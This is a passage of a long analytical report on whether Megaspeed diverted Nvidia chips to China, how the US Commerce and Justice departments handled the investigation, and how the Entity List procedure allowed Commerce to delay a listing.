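| Trump telephoned Musk, and Lutnick offered "options" after the decision | Axios's unnamed sources alone | Unconfirmed |

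## What is Megaspeed, and what is the evidence that it diverted chips?

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that buys servers containing Nvidia chips, installs them in rented data centres in Southeast Asia and sells computing time on them. Within three years of its founding, it was Nvidia's largest customer in the region. There is strong evidence that Chinese companies, especially Alibaba, contracted to use its servers over the internet, which was generally lawful at the time. The evidence that chips physically went to China was mostly circumstantial until 8 December 2026, when US prosecutors unsealed an indictment alleging that a Chinese executive had helped ship servers there on Megaspeed's behalf.

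### From 7Road to Megaspeed

Megaspeed used to be the Singapore arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company. 7Road's owners include the Chinese central government and several local governments, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). According to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), a Thai summary of a Bloomberg investigation, 7Road sold Megaspeed to Huang Le Ltd, a British Virgin Islands company that Alice Huang controlled (Huang Le is her Chinese name). In November 2023, Huang Le Ltd sold it to a Singapore shell company belonging to Tan Yong Pong, also known as James Tan. Four days later, Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner.

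The sale to Tan matters legally because, as The New York Times pointed out, Megaspeed's purchases would have been illegal if it had still been a Chinese subsidiary. So if Tan is only a nominee for Chinese owners, the exports to Megaspeed in Malaysia broke the rules even if every server is still there.

Nvidia's compliance team looked into this and concluded that Megaspeed was "wholly owned and operated by a company based and headquartered outside China". That matches the registered ownership, but the registered owner is hard to find. The shell company's address led the Times to an accounting firm whose staff did not know how to reach Tan. A human resources manager at Megaspeed told the paper that Tan was never in the office and that most of the directors were based in China. A family member at Tan's registered home in Singapore told The Straits Times that he did not live there and was believed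 to be in China. Such an absence is odd for the sole director of a company that spends billions of dollars, though an absent owner is not necessarily a nominee.

Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026) quotes a CNN report in which one commentator drew a much stronger conclusion, finding it hard not to see "a Chinese state-sponsored network" for getting around the controls. The commentator inferred this from the company's origins and rapid growth, but both would look the same if Megaspeed had only been renting computing power to Chinese customers.

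Alice Huang was Megaspeed's managing director for its first eight months, also called herself its chief executive, and left in 2025. US intelligence suspects her of working for China, which has denied the spying allegations. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, has acknowledged a relationship with her. This matters for export control because Nvidia was responsible for vetting Megaspeed as a customer. The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that he broke the law, according to *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026).

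### Customers, suppliers and data centres

At the end of 2023 Megaspeed held $5.7 million in cash, according to Thairath's summary. Its reported assets grew from $33 million that year to about $3 billion the next. In October 2025 the Times still could not establish where the money for the chips had come from.

Part of the answer may be in Megaspeed's internal records, which Reuters obtained a year later. Reuters' *Megaspeed records uncover US$13bil in Nvidia deals involving Chinese firms* (2026) says they list 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. The recurring customer is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest deals, including two entries from March 2025 for refundable deposits of $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion. They cover 615 computing modules and 440 systems with Blackwell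 chips, under an agreement that runs to March 2028.

If Apex paid those deposits, Alibaba was in effect lending Megaspeed the money to buy machines that Alibaba wanted to use. This would explain how a company with so little cash could buy so much, at least from 2025. It would also make the arrangement look less like ordinary cloud rental. The Times noted that the authorities can find remote service unlawful if the data-centre company is acting on behalf of a Chinese company.

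Megaspeed did most of its buying through Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary it set up in early 2024. At the address on Speedmatrix's shipping records, the Times found a run-down storefront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign. The main supplier was Aivres Systems, a California company linked to the Chinese server maker Inspur. BIS had put Inspur on the Entity List in 2023 for supporting the Chinese military. But Aivres is based in the United States and records its sales as a US company, and legal experts told the Times that this allowed it to buy Nvidia chips freely.

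The largest orders from Aivres in the internal records are:

- 249 computing modules with GB300 Blackwell chips, for $804 million, in July 2025, plus $136 million of components for them
- 2,362 servers with H100 chips, for $578 million
- 2,248 servers with H200 chips, for $547 million
- 1,088 more H100 servers, for $265 million
- 818 more H200 servers, for about $199 million

Megaspeed leased data center space for this hardware mainly in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and also had projects in Indonesia and Thailand. Its agreement with YTL DC South was worth $897 million and covered 96 megawatts over seven years. A separate proposed deal, worth $781 million, was for a 100-megawatt site due in 2026.

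Some landlords have since backed out. Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, told its lenders in February 2026 that another customer had taken all 68.4 megawatts it had earmarked for Megaspeed, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reported that the operator DayOne cut ties with Speedmatrix after the US listing.

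### Do the totals overlap?

News reports and politicians have put very different values on Megaspeed's business with Nvidia. The totals overlap heavily and should not be added together.

| Total | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly $2 billion | More than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology to Speedmatrix, June 2024 to June 2025 | The New York Times, from the trade-data platform ImportGenius |
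| About $4 billion | Nvidia sales to Megaspeed | Members of Congress |
| At least $4.6 billion | About 136,000 chips imported into Malaysia and Indonesia, 2023 to November 2025 | Bloomberg, from customs data, as summarised by Thairath Online |
| At least $4.8 billion | Equipment bought by Speedmatrix alone, June 2024 to February 2026 | Press reports |
| $13.3 billion | 110 internal contract approvals, 2024 and 2025 | Reuters, from Megaspeed's records |

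The first four totals mostly count the same servers over different periods and in different countries. The $4.8 billion should include nearly everything in the Times's figure and most of what Bloomberg counted in Malaysia. The $4 billion is probably not independent evidence either. For example, Senator Tom Cotton's letter to Lutnick about Megaspeed on 13 October 2025 drew on a press investigation (Office of Senator Cotton, 2025).

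The $13.3 billion that Reuters' main story described as contracts for Nvidia hardware also includes loans, building leases, amendments and deposits that Megaspeed would have to pay back. The two big deposits alone make up more than a quarter of the total. Some machines also seem to appear twice. Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 H200 servers from Aivres for $547 million, and a $445 million agreement with Apex covers 2,248 computing modules, which are probably the same machines on their way from supplier to customer.

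Reuters could not establish which of the transactions went ahead, but the customs data suggests that many did. At eight chips per server, the H100 and H200 orders listed above would come to about 52,000 chips. Bloomberg counted 136,000 imported chips. More than half were Blackwells, which leaves just under 68,000 for all the older types.

### The missing Blackwells

These import records are good evidence that Megaspeed bought many chips, but not that it sent any to China. Speedmatrix could lawfully import the chips into Malaysia, and anyone smuggling them onward would be unlikely to declare it to customs. Malaysia's trade ministry said in November 2026 that it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026).

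Bloomberg's count implies that Megaspeed had imported more than 68,000 Blackwell chips by November 2025, most of them imported at least six months before Bloomberg published its investigation that December. But Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand when they visited Megaspeed's data centres, according to inventory details that US officials received. This account comes from Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, which summarises the Bloomberg investigation.

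An Nvidia official replied that the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. But the official would not say whether the number of chips in the warehouses matched the number missing from the data centres. That comparison would have settled the matter, and Nvidia could presumably have made it.

An earlier sign of the same problem came in September 2024, when a BIS official carrying out an end-use check in Malaysia found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes. Boxed equipment is suspicious because a company can show it to inspectors and then ship it elsewhere.

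The mismatch could also have an innocent explanation, since Megaspeed was buying chips faster than anyone could build data centres for them, and some of the capacity it had arranged was not due until 2026. But storing chips for months is expensive because they lose value as newer models come out, and a customer with billions of dollars on deposit would want to start using them. The mismatch is therefore a good reason to suspect that chips went missing, but it does not show where they went. According to Thairath's summary, Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China. In October 2025, people familiar with the inspection told the Times that US officials suspected diversion but had no conclusive evidence.

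### Alibaba and remote access

The contracts with Alibaba's subsidiary suggest remote access. They are for computing services, and include monthly agreements worth around $14 million to $16 million each in late 2024. Some of the machines were meant for a project in Indonesia. The human resources manager who spoke to the Times said most of Megaspeed's clients were Chinese. Thairath's summary also lists Alibaba as a key customer.

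This evidence counts to some extent against smuggling. A server being rented out in Johor cannot also be in Shenzhen, and Alibaba had little need to smuggle chips it could legally use remotely. The demand also gives Megaspeed an ordinary commercial reason for buying so many chips.

However, the contracts do not fully clear Megaspeed. Reuters could not establish who ultimately used all the equipment or whether any required US export licences were obtained. The approvals for customer contracts also don't show where each machine ended up. If a Chinese parent secretly controlled Megaspeed, or if Megaspeed was acting for Alibaba rather than selling to it, the exports may have been unlawful even if the chips stayed where they were supposed to be.

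### Chips in Shanghai

According to Moon's *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips* (2026), Bloomberg reporters described a network of Chinese companies that smuggled Nvidia chips, with Alice Huang at the centre. A later Bloomberg story, *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to her. Washington has never allowed Blackwell chips to be sold to China, so if the report is right, somebody broke the export rules.

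The Shanghai finding is only weakly connected to Megaspeed. A data centre with links to the company's former head could have received its chips from anyone, and the finding would be much more damaging if serial numbers matched servers that Speedmatrix had imported. Radar Digital's *Gigabyte traces Blackwell chips from China to Malaysia* (2026) reported that the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte had traced a system with 72 Blackwell chips to a customer it had supplied in Malaysia. The system had turned up in Shanghai, where someone had used it as collateral for a loan of about $14 million. That supports the general suspicion that chips were leaking from Malaysia to China, but many companies in Malaysia buy such systems, and 72 chips are a tiny fraction of the number in question.

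The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* gives a far larger figure of 240,000 banned chips, mostly H100s and H200s, that Huang reportedly helped move into China. This is difficult to reconcile with the customs data, which show Megaspeed importing fewer than 68,000 pre-Blackwell chips. Either the 240,000 includes many chips that other companies bought, or the customs data missed many of Megaspeed's imports. The figure should not be treated as an estimate of what Megaspeed diverted.

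### The December indictment

The most direct allegation is in the U.S. Department of Justice's press release of 8 December, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Prosecutors in New York accuse Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive, of conspiring with Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and others to divert servers to China, "including on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers". Liaw and Chang had faced charges since March. Lutnick was among the officials who announced the new indictment.

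Shao allegedly financed the purchase of servers for Megaspeed, helped coordinate their shipment to China and used companies he controlled to hide who the orders were for. Scribner reported that the alleged recipients included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. The Associated Press' *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) called this the administration's most definitive allegation yet that Megaspeed had facilitated smuggling.

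If prosecutors can prove this, it is clearly diversion, and remote access is no defence. It would also identify a second source of the money that the Times could not trace.

The indictment's allegations have not been proven in court. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Chang and Shao are fugitives, so a jury may never hear the case against Shao, the defendant most closely tied to Megaspeed. Another man from the original case, the broker Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, pleaded guilty in October, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion*. His plea makes it more likely that a smuggling scheme existed, but not necessarily that Megaspeed was part of it. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed or Nvidia in the case.

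It is also unclear how much of the scheme involved Megaspeed. The servers in the case were worth about $2.5 billion and allegedly went to Megaspeed and other customers. They seem to be largely different machines from those in the trade records. Faisal wrote that the group used a pass-through company and a chain of brokers to deceive the compliance team at the listed American server manufacturer Liaw co-founded, whereas most of Speedmatrix's recorded imports came from Aivres. So the indictment may reveal a second supply route without explaining the missing Blackwells.

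### What Megaspeed and Nvidia say

Megaspeed has consistently denied wrongdoing. It told the Times in October 2025 that it was "operating fully in compliance with all applicable laws", including the US export rules, and declined to comment further. After Bloomberg's investigation two months later, it again denied any part in illegal deliveries and said the article could cause misunderstandings. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that in late 2026 the company announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted chips. A credible audit would have to match serial numbers against import records, because simply counting the chips would repeat what Nvidia did in 2025.

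Nvidia bases its defence on its own inspections. Its staff made several spot checks of Megaspeed's sites in 2025, including one in the week the Times published its article. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told the paper that the staff had "found no evidence of diversion" and that Megaspeed was running "a small commercial cloud" of a kind the rules allowed. Nvidia later said that all the chips were accounted for.

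These checks deserve some weight, since Nvidia knew what it had shipped and US investigators could have caught it if it lied. But Nvidia had also approved the customer and profited from the sales, so it was partly checking its own judgement. "A small commercial cloud" is also a strange description of a company that had imported billions of dollars' worth of chips. It would fit the few thousand Blackwells that Nvidia's teams saw running, which makes it more important to find out what happened to the rest.

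Nvidia's statement that it put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025 further complicates the defence. Nvidia will not sell or ship to companies on this internal list. It did not mention the listing to the Times in October. It confirmed only that Megaspeed had not submitted new orders for months and did not explain why, while its officials maintained that Megaspeed had raised no red flags.

Nvidia may have stopped selling to Megaspeed only as a precaution. BIS had told Nvidia about its concerns after the check in September 2024, and a supplier can drop a customer without believing that the customer has broken the law. But Nvidia's statements that autumn gave the impression that it saw nothing wrong with Megaspeed, when by its own later account it had been refusing to supply the company for four months.

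The decision also did not stop Megaspeed from getting chips. The $804 million order for GB300 modules dates from July 2025, a month after Nvidia says it acted, and customs data shows another batch of Blackwells arriving in November. Some of these may have been older orders already on their way. But Megaspeed bought mainly from Aivres and other server makers, so Nvidia's refusal to deal with it directly would have had little effect unless Nvidia also made its resellers refuse. An Entity List restriction would have bound all of these sellers.

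## Was the investigation of Megaspeed held back?

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and the Justice Department took over the case the following year. Accounts of why differ. The New York Times reported that officials moved the case because Nvidia's top lawyer had contacted the investigators and said their boss, Jeffrey Kessler, had allowed it. The two departments describe the move as the next step after an inspection of Megaspeed. There is fairly good evidence that the lawyer's contact with investigators disrupted Commerce's work, but much weaker evidence that anyone at Commerce meant to protect Megaspeed.

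The criminal investigation of Megaspeed was separate from the decision to add the company to the Entity List, and a listing requires much less proof than a prosecution. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) reported that on 10 November 2026 the company was still off the list while the Justice Department was investigating it. Two weeks later BIS had listed Megaspeed, but prosecutors still had not charged it. Lutnick could therefore have delayed the listing without interfering with the investigation, so evidence of a delay would not show that he held back the investigation.

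### The inquiry up to June 2025

In a joint statement published on 17 November (Department of Justice, 2026), the Commerce and Justice departments said that Commerce noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion and opened its investigation in 2024. Joe Biden was president then, and Lutnick became commerce secretary only in February 2025. The departments nevertheless credited the investigation to "the excellent work of the Department of Commerce under Secretary Howard Lutnick".

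Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told two House committees in a sworn interview on 2 December 2026 that US authorities had asked late in 2024 for records related to Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). He did not say which authority had asked. If it was BIS, the request probably followed from its end-use check in Malaysia in September 2024. If it was the FBI or a prosecutor, the Justice Department was interested in Megaspeed long before it took over the case, and the handover would look less abrupt.

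In May 2025 BIS asked Nvidia for much broader records, covering direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Indirect sales mattered because Megaspeed bought most of its servers from other manufacturers. By then, at least four months had passed since the investigation began. In their statement, the departments did not explain the gap.

In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list, and BIS agents carried out an end-use check at the company together with Singaporean law enforcement officials. The agents also interviewed Alice Huang, whom the departments described as Megaspeed's chief executive.

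The departments called this visit an "enforcement action", though it consisted of an inspection and an interview. They did not disclose what the agents found. CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reported that the visit took place in Singapore. Megaspeed had leased most of its data-centre space across the border in Johor, so the agents probably could not have accounted for most of the company's servers that day, even if everything they saw was in order.

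### Teter's contacts with Commerce

In 2025, Teter called Kessler. Weeks later, someone at Commerce told the agents on the case to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler, according to YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026), which drew on a report carried by Yahoo Finance. A separate order barred the agents from naming Megaspeed in external communications.

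In August Teter emailed the agents directly, asking for information about the inquiry and writing that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to approach them. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep handling the case strictly according to the rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, citing the Times report). Kessler replied within hours, according to Public Trust Tracker.

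That reply is weak evidence in Kessler's favour. The account of it comes from an unnamed Commerce official, and Kessler wrote it after his own agents had raised the problem with him in writing, when any other answer would have been foolish. The same official said Kessler did not direct the agents to share information with Nvidia. It is not publicly known whether Kessler had given Teter permission to contact the agents, or what he thought Teter would ask them.

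Both orders to the agents could have had ordinary purposes. Investigators often avoid naming the company they are investigating, and a single channel stops a large company from asking one official after another until one agrees. But Commerce chose a political appointee who had just spoken to Nvidia's lawyer as the channel. Nvidia's sales records were among the best evidence of what Megaspeed had bought, and the single-channel order meant the agents needed Kessler's clearance to ask for more of them. The department has not named the official behind this order or explained that person's authority to issue it, and any effect on the pace of the investigation is also unknown. As YAC News rightly cautions, the sequence of events does not show that Teter's call prompted the order.

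Nvidia says Teter contacted the department to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal shipments. By its own account, it had stopped selling to Megaspeed two months before his August email, so it had less reason to protect a customer. But it still had to answer for its past sales, and *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bloomberg had found later imports. Nvidia's lawyer also told a White House official that the company had cut Megaspeed off and that Alice Huang was "not as important" there as she claimed, although BIS agents had considered her important enough to interview.

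John Moolenaar and Brian Mast, the House committee chairmen who questioned Teter, have suggested a more troubling motive. Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026) refers to Nvidia "engaging with the U.S. government in response to Alice Huang's request for information" about Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed. If this means the August emails, Nvidia's lawyer was questioning US investigators at the prompting of Huang, whom they had interviewed two months earlier. That would be much harder to defend than a supplier asking how to comply with the rules. But the announcement does not date the contact, so it may have been a different conversation. The chairmen are also arguing for stronger export controls.

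Teter also worked with Commerce on policy. He testified that a senior official there had asked him to help work out the terms on which Chinese companies could buy advanced chips, according to *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026), which does not name the official. Teter sent a draft to prospective buyers and included their edits in a proposal for Washington. The chairmen named Alibaba as one of the companies Nvidia had helped, and an Alibaba subsidiary was also Megaspeed's recurring customer.

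Governments routinely consult companies about rules, and this work concerned licensed sales of the H200, not Megaspeed. But it shows how closely the department worked with a company whose sales its own agents were examining. Because of that relationship, a call from Teter to Kessler may have seemed unremarkable to both men, but it also gave the agents reason to worry about the call.

### Why did the case move to the Justice Department?

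Ana Swanson and Devlin Barrett of The New York Times reported on 9 November that the agents were deep into their investigation when work "came to a sudden halt" late in 2025. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) reproduces long extracts from the article. The Times acknowledged that agents often speak to a company's representatives about a case, but these agents were alarmed that Teter had used their superior's name.

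Some officials thought Kessler's dealings with Nvidia broke government procedure and could taint the case. His conversations with the company might have needed investigating, and his own subordinates could hardly have investigated him. A defence lawyer could also have used his dealings with Nvidia to attack a later prosecution. The Justice Department therefore asked Commerce to pause its work and took over the case, according to the Times's sources. Some of those sources thought Kessler might have caused the problem inadvertently.

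According to the body of the report, officials moved the case to protect it. That is less damning than the headline, in which Nvidia intervened and the inquiry halted. Commerce stopped investigating, but the investigation continued in another department, which Kessler and Lutnick did not run. Commerce could not have finished a criminal case alone, because it can fine companies but only the Justice Department can prosecute them.

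In their joint statement, the departments wrote that Justice took the lead role "following this enforcement action", meaning the check and interview of June 2025, but they gave no date for the handover. A handover late in 2025 would also have followed the June check, so their wording does not contradict the Times. They said they wanted to correct inaccurate information in public reporting, but did not identify any report or error. They also did not mention Teter, Kessler or a pause.

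| Point | The New York Times | Joint statement | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce began the investigation in 2024 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Justice now leads a criminal investigation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Teter emailed the agents and cited Kessler | Yes, in August 2025 | Not mentioned | No; a Commerce official described the emails to the Times |
| When the case moved | Late 2025 | After the June 2025 check | No |
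| Commerce stopped work | Yes, at Justice's request | Not mentioned; the departments say they are "working together" | Only if Commerce never paused |
| Why the case moved | To keep Kessler's contact with Nvidia from compromising it | No reason given, but presented as a normal next step | Yes, in emphasis |

The departments had the chance to deny that the emails existed or that Justice had asked for a pause, but denied neither. This makes the Times's account more credible, although officials may have wanted to avoid discussing evidence in an open case.

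The timing in the Times account is still slightly unclear. Its sources said the transfer happened quickly, but the emails date from August and the halt came late in the year. If several months passed between them, something else may have contributed to the decision, such as prosecutors concluding that the case was strong enough to take over. The emails and the request for a pause would probably resolve this. Senators asked Commerce to preserve such records in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted on 11 November.

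It is also unclear how much the handover delayed the investigation. New investigators have to learn a case, and the public saw no result for about a year. But prosecutors usually work in secret until they bring charges, and smuggling cases involving companies in several countries are slow even without a handover.

### Did other smuggling cases stall?

CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), published on 3 December, makes a broader allegation. It reports that Commerce investigators turned to the FBI as their smuggling cases stalled. "Cases died inside Commerce," one former official told CBS. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes the report's main claims, which are that dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025, and that agents grew so frustrated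 by interference from Lutnick and others that they began sending cases to the FBI.

Sending cases to the FBI means asking another agency to pursue suspected smugglers. It does not necessarily mean that the agents reported Lutnick himself for wrongdoing, though the story has encouraged that impression.

If the CBS report is right, it is more serious for Lutnick than the Megaspeed handover. CBS's sources described a pattern across dozens of cases and blamed Lutnick and his deputies, while the Times described one case in which a lawyer's email created a conflict of interest, and named Kessler as the official involved. The Megaspeed transfer might be part of that pattern, but the Times reported that the Justice Department asked for the case, whereas CBS described agents who sought help themselves.

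The CBS account relies on unnamed insiders, including former officials, and people who have left a department on bad terms may exaggerate. Two weeks earlier, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) had reported former officials' complaints of "chaos", "micromanaging" and failures to act on evidence of smuggling. An investigator who thinks a boss is meddling may mistake ordinary supervision for obstruction. But these sources are useful witnesses because they seem to have had little stake in the rivalry between Bessent and Lutnick. To judge the claim properly, outsiders would need the dates on which agents opened cases, asked for approval and received an answer.

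Commerce had already rejected the general charge of weak enforcement. In November a BIS spokesman said the bureau "conducts all enforcement strictly by the book" and that enforcement was at an all-time high. In the joint statement, the departments said the government had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under Trump. They also said Commerce had imposed 18 times as much in export-control penalties as under Biden.

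These figures rule out a complete halt across the government, since the administration was prosecuting some smugglers. They do not disprove what CBS's sources said, because dozens of other investigations could have stalled while these six led to charges. The Justice Department also brings the charges, including any that result from cases Commerce agents took to the FBI. The departments did not say how many of the six began at Commerce, or when. The penalties cover every kind of export-control case, and one or two large settlements could account for much of the increase.

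### Where the inquiries stood in early December 2026

The criminal investigation of Megaspeed was still open on 7 December, when EconoTimes reported that the authorities had not filed charges. The next day prosecutors unsealed the indictment of Shuwei Shao. They had added him to an existing case, so it is unclear whether the investigation that Commerce started in 2024 contributed to the charges. If it did, the handover did not stop Commerce's work from being used. Commerce has not announced that it has resumed its own inquiry, but according to the joint statement, BIS is working with the Justice Department on the case.

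Singapore, which is conducting a separate investigation, asked the US for help in September 2025, a month after Teter's emails. It says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker's summary of a Washington Post report. Singaporean officers had joined BIS agents for the June check, which makes the complaint awkward for the US government. The transfer between departments could explain some of the poor cooperation. US agencies also may not have wanted to share their intelligence about Alice Huang.

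It is less clear what the government has done to investigate Nvidia. Trump said on 9 November that the FBI was "looking into" a matter involving Jensen Huang. Later that month, three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the Justice Department had cleared Huang without a formal investigation, according to Raw Story's *Todd Blanche cleared Nvidia CEO without ever opening formal probe into him* (2026). Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 6 December that there was "absolutely" no evidence that Huang or Nvidia had committed a crime, according to ABC News' *Blanche* (2026). His statement is less reassuring if his department never formally looked for such evidence.

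Blanche also said that day that the Justice Department was not investigating Lutnick, as EconoTimes' *Blanche Denies Justice Department Probe Into Lutnick Over Nvidia Export Controls* (2026) reported. By then, Lutnick's Senate testimony, which he had first agreed to give on 10 December, was due on 17 December.

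## How could one department hold up a decision the president had made?

Commerce has only one vote on whether to list a company, so the other departments could have outvoted it or taken the dispute to Trump. But Commerce also passes proposals to the other departments before the vote and publishes the final rule afterward, and the regulations set no deadline for either step. It could therefore delay a listing for months, though only for as long as Trump tolerated the delay.

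### From proposal to published rule

The committee can list a company on fairly modest evidence. BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* requires "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Its examples include obstructing an end-use check and acting in ways that risk breaking the export rules.

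The boxed equipment in Malaysia and the missing Blackwells probably met this standard by the end of 2025, so Commerce's reported wish for more information is a fairly weak reason for the delay.

BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out the procedure:

1. Any department on the End-User Review Committee may propose a company by writing to the chair, who is a Commerce official.
2. The chair circulates the proposal to the other departments. This is the chair's duty, but it has no deadline.
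3. The committee votes within 30 days of circulation, unless every member agrees to postpone.
4. A majority is enough to add a company, while removing one takes a unanimous vote.
5. A department that dislikes the result can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the president. If either the committee or an appeal body fails to reach a majority in time, the matter moves up anyway.
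6. The chair sends the final decision to BIS, which drafts the change to the list. This step has no deadline either.

CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, had the same text when checked in August 2026, so these rules applied during the dispute.

*Administration of Export Controls* (1995), an executive order signed by President Clinton and amended since, sets short deadlines for appeals. A department has five days to appeal, and each of the two appeal bodies then has 11 days to decide. Counting the 30 days before the first vote, a contested proposal should reach the president within about ten weeks of circulation. If the State Department had proposed Megaspeed in mid-May and the chair had circulated the proposal at once, any dispute would have reached Trump by late July. The order sets no deadline for the president's decision.

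### Could the other departments have outvoted Commerce?

They probably could have, though the result might have depended on the Energy Department. The Treasury takes part only "where appropriate", and the regulation does not specify who decides when that is.

| Departments in favour of listing | If the Treasury votes | If the Treasury does not vote |
|---|---|---|
| State, Defense, Energy and Treasury | 4–1, listed | 3–1, listed |
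| State, Defense and Treasury, but not Energy | 3–2, listed | 2–2, moves up to the first appeal body |

The table is based on the assumption that each department has one vote. This rule is not explicit in the regulation, but *HR 7151*, a 2024 U.S. House bill, would have written it into law.

The Financial Times reportedly counted Energy among the supporters of a listing, though Bessent did not count it. Even a tie would have protected Commerce only briefly, because the matter would have gone to higher-level officials until a majority agreed or it reached Trump.

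Bessent had less power in this procedure than his role in the quarrel suggests, because the 1995 order gives the Treasury no seat on either appeal body. He would have needed Rubio or Hegseth to take the case further. Lutnick would have chaired the Export Administration Review Board, which consists of cabinet secretaries, but would have had only one vote.

No formal proposal to list Megaspeed, or vote on one, is publicly known from before November. The closest thing to evidence is *英媒：美国当局尚未将与所谓“中国间谍”有关联的公司列入黑名单* (2026), a summary of the Financial Times report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. According to one source in the summary, Commerce had spent two months trying to delay new additions to the list, but it was unclear whether Megaspeed was among the companies under consideration. Sputnik is a poor source for this because it also reported that State, Energy and the Pentagon opposed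 listing Megaspeed, the reverse of other accounts of the same report.

Axios and the New York Times described arguments in meetings of deputies and cabinet secretaries, which can put pressure on Commerce but cannot list a company. Bessent's statement that four bodies had favoured a listing "for months" leaves open whether any of them asked for a vote. If none did, they share responsibility for the delay, because State and Defense could each have started the procedure without Lutnick's permission.

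Kessler reportedly replied at a deputies' meeting that the decision was Lutnick's. That does not match the regulations either, because the secretary has no veto over the committee and formally takes part only at the second appeal. Kessler may have meant that Lutnick would decide how Commerce voted, which would be normal. But if everyone at the meeting accepted that Lutnick could decide the matter alone, they gave him more power than the regulations do.

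### Winning the vote may not be enough

The other departments had good reason to doubt that a vote would settle the matter. In June 2026, Reuters reported that the committee had approved listing more than 100 companies the year before, including the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT, but that they had still not been listed. Committee approval normally comes before a listing but does not by itself put a company on the list, as Stan (2026) explained in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

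The appeals do not help much with this problem. They are for departments that are unhappy with the outcome of a vote, so a department that won has nothing to appeal. The regulation also treats a final decision as clearance from every member department. This is meant to save time, since nobody else has to approve the text, but it leaves the other departments with no further formal step if BIS does not publish the rule.

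Bessent was therefore right that "Commerce has the pen" in drafting and publication, but Commerce does not have sole power to decide. Rogelberg wrote that the decision "ultimately lay with Lutnick". That may have been true in practice, but the regulations do not give him the final say.

It is unclear who paused the listing of the 100 companies. Reuters attributed the pause to the Trump administration, which was trying to avoid tension with Beijing, while Rogelberg described it as Lutnick's decision. If the White House wanted the pause, Commerce was following the president's policy, and listing Megaspeed would have needed an exception. If Lutnick imposed it himself, the treatment of Megaspeed was part of a much larger pattern.

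Drafting time does not explain a delay of months. A listing rule consists mainly of names, addresses and licence terms, and the regulations set no minimum time for any step. According to Bot Mutiny, the rule that BIS filed on 23 November attributes the decision to the committee. If the committee voted after the Oval Office meeting of 5 November, the vote, drafting and filing took at most 18 days in total.

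Commerce could also have acted faster under section 744.11, which lets BIS notify individual sellers that they need a licence to supply a particular company. A notice requires the same evidence as a listing, and BIS can give it orally if it follows up in writing within two working days. It binds only the sellers who receive it, so BIS would have had to contact Nvidia, Aivres and any other likely supplier, and a broker it did not know about could have kept selling. Still, Commerce could have used such notices to stop most large sales to Megaspeed while it gathered the information it said it needed. No such notice about Megaspeed is publicly known.

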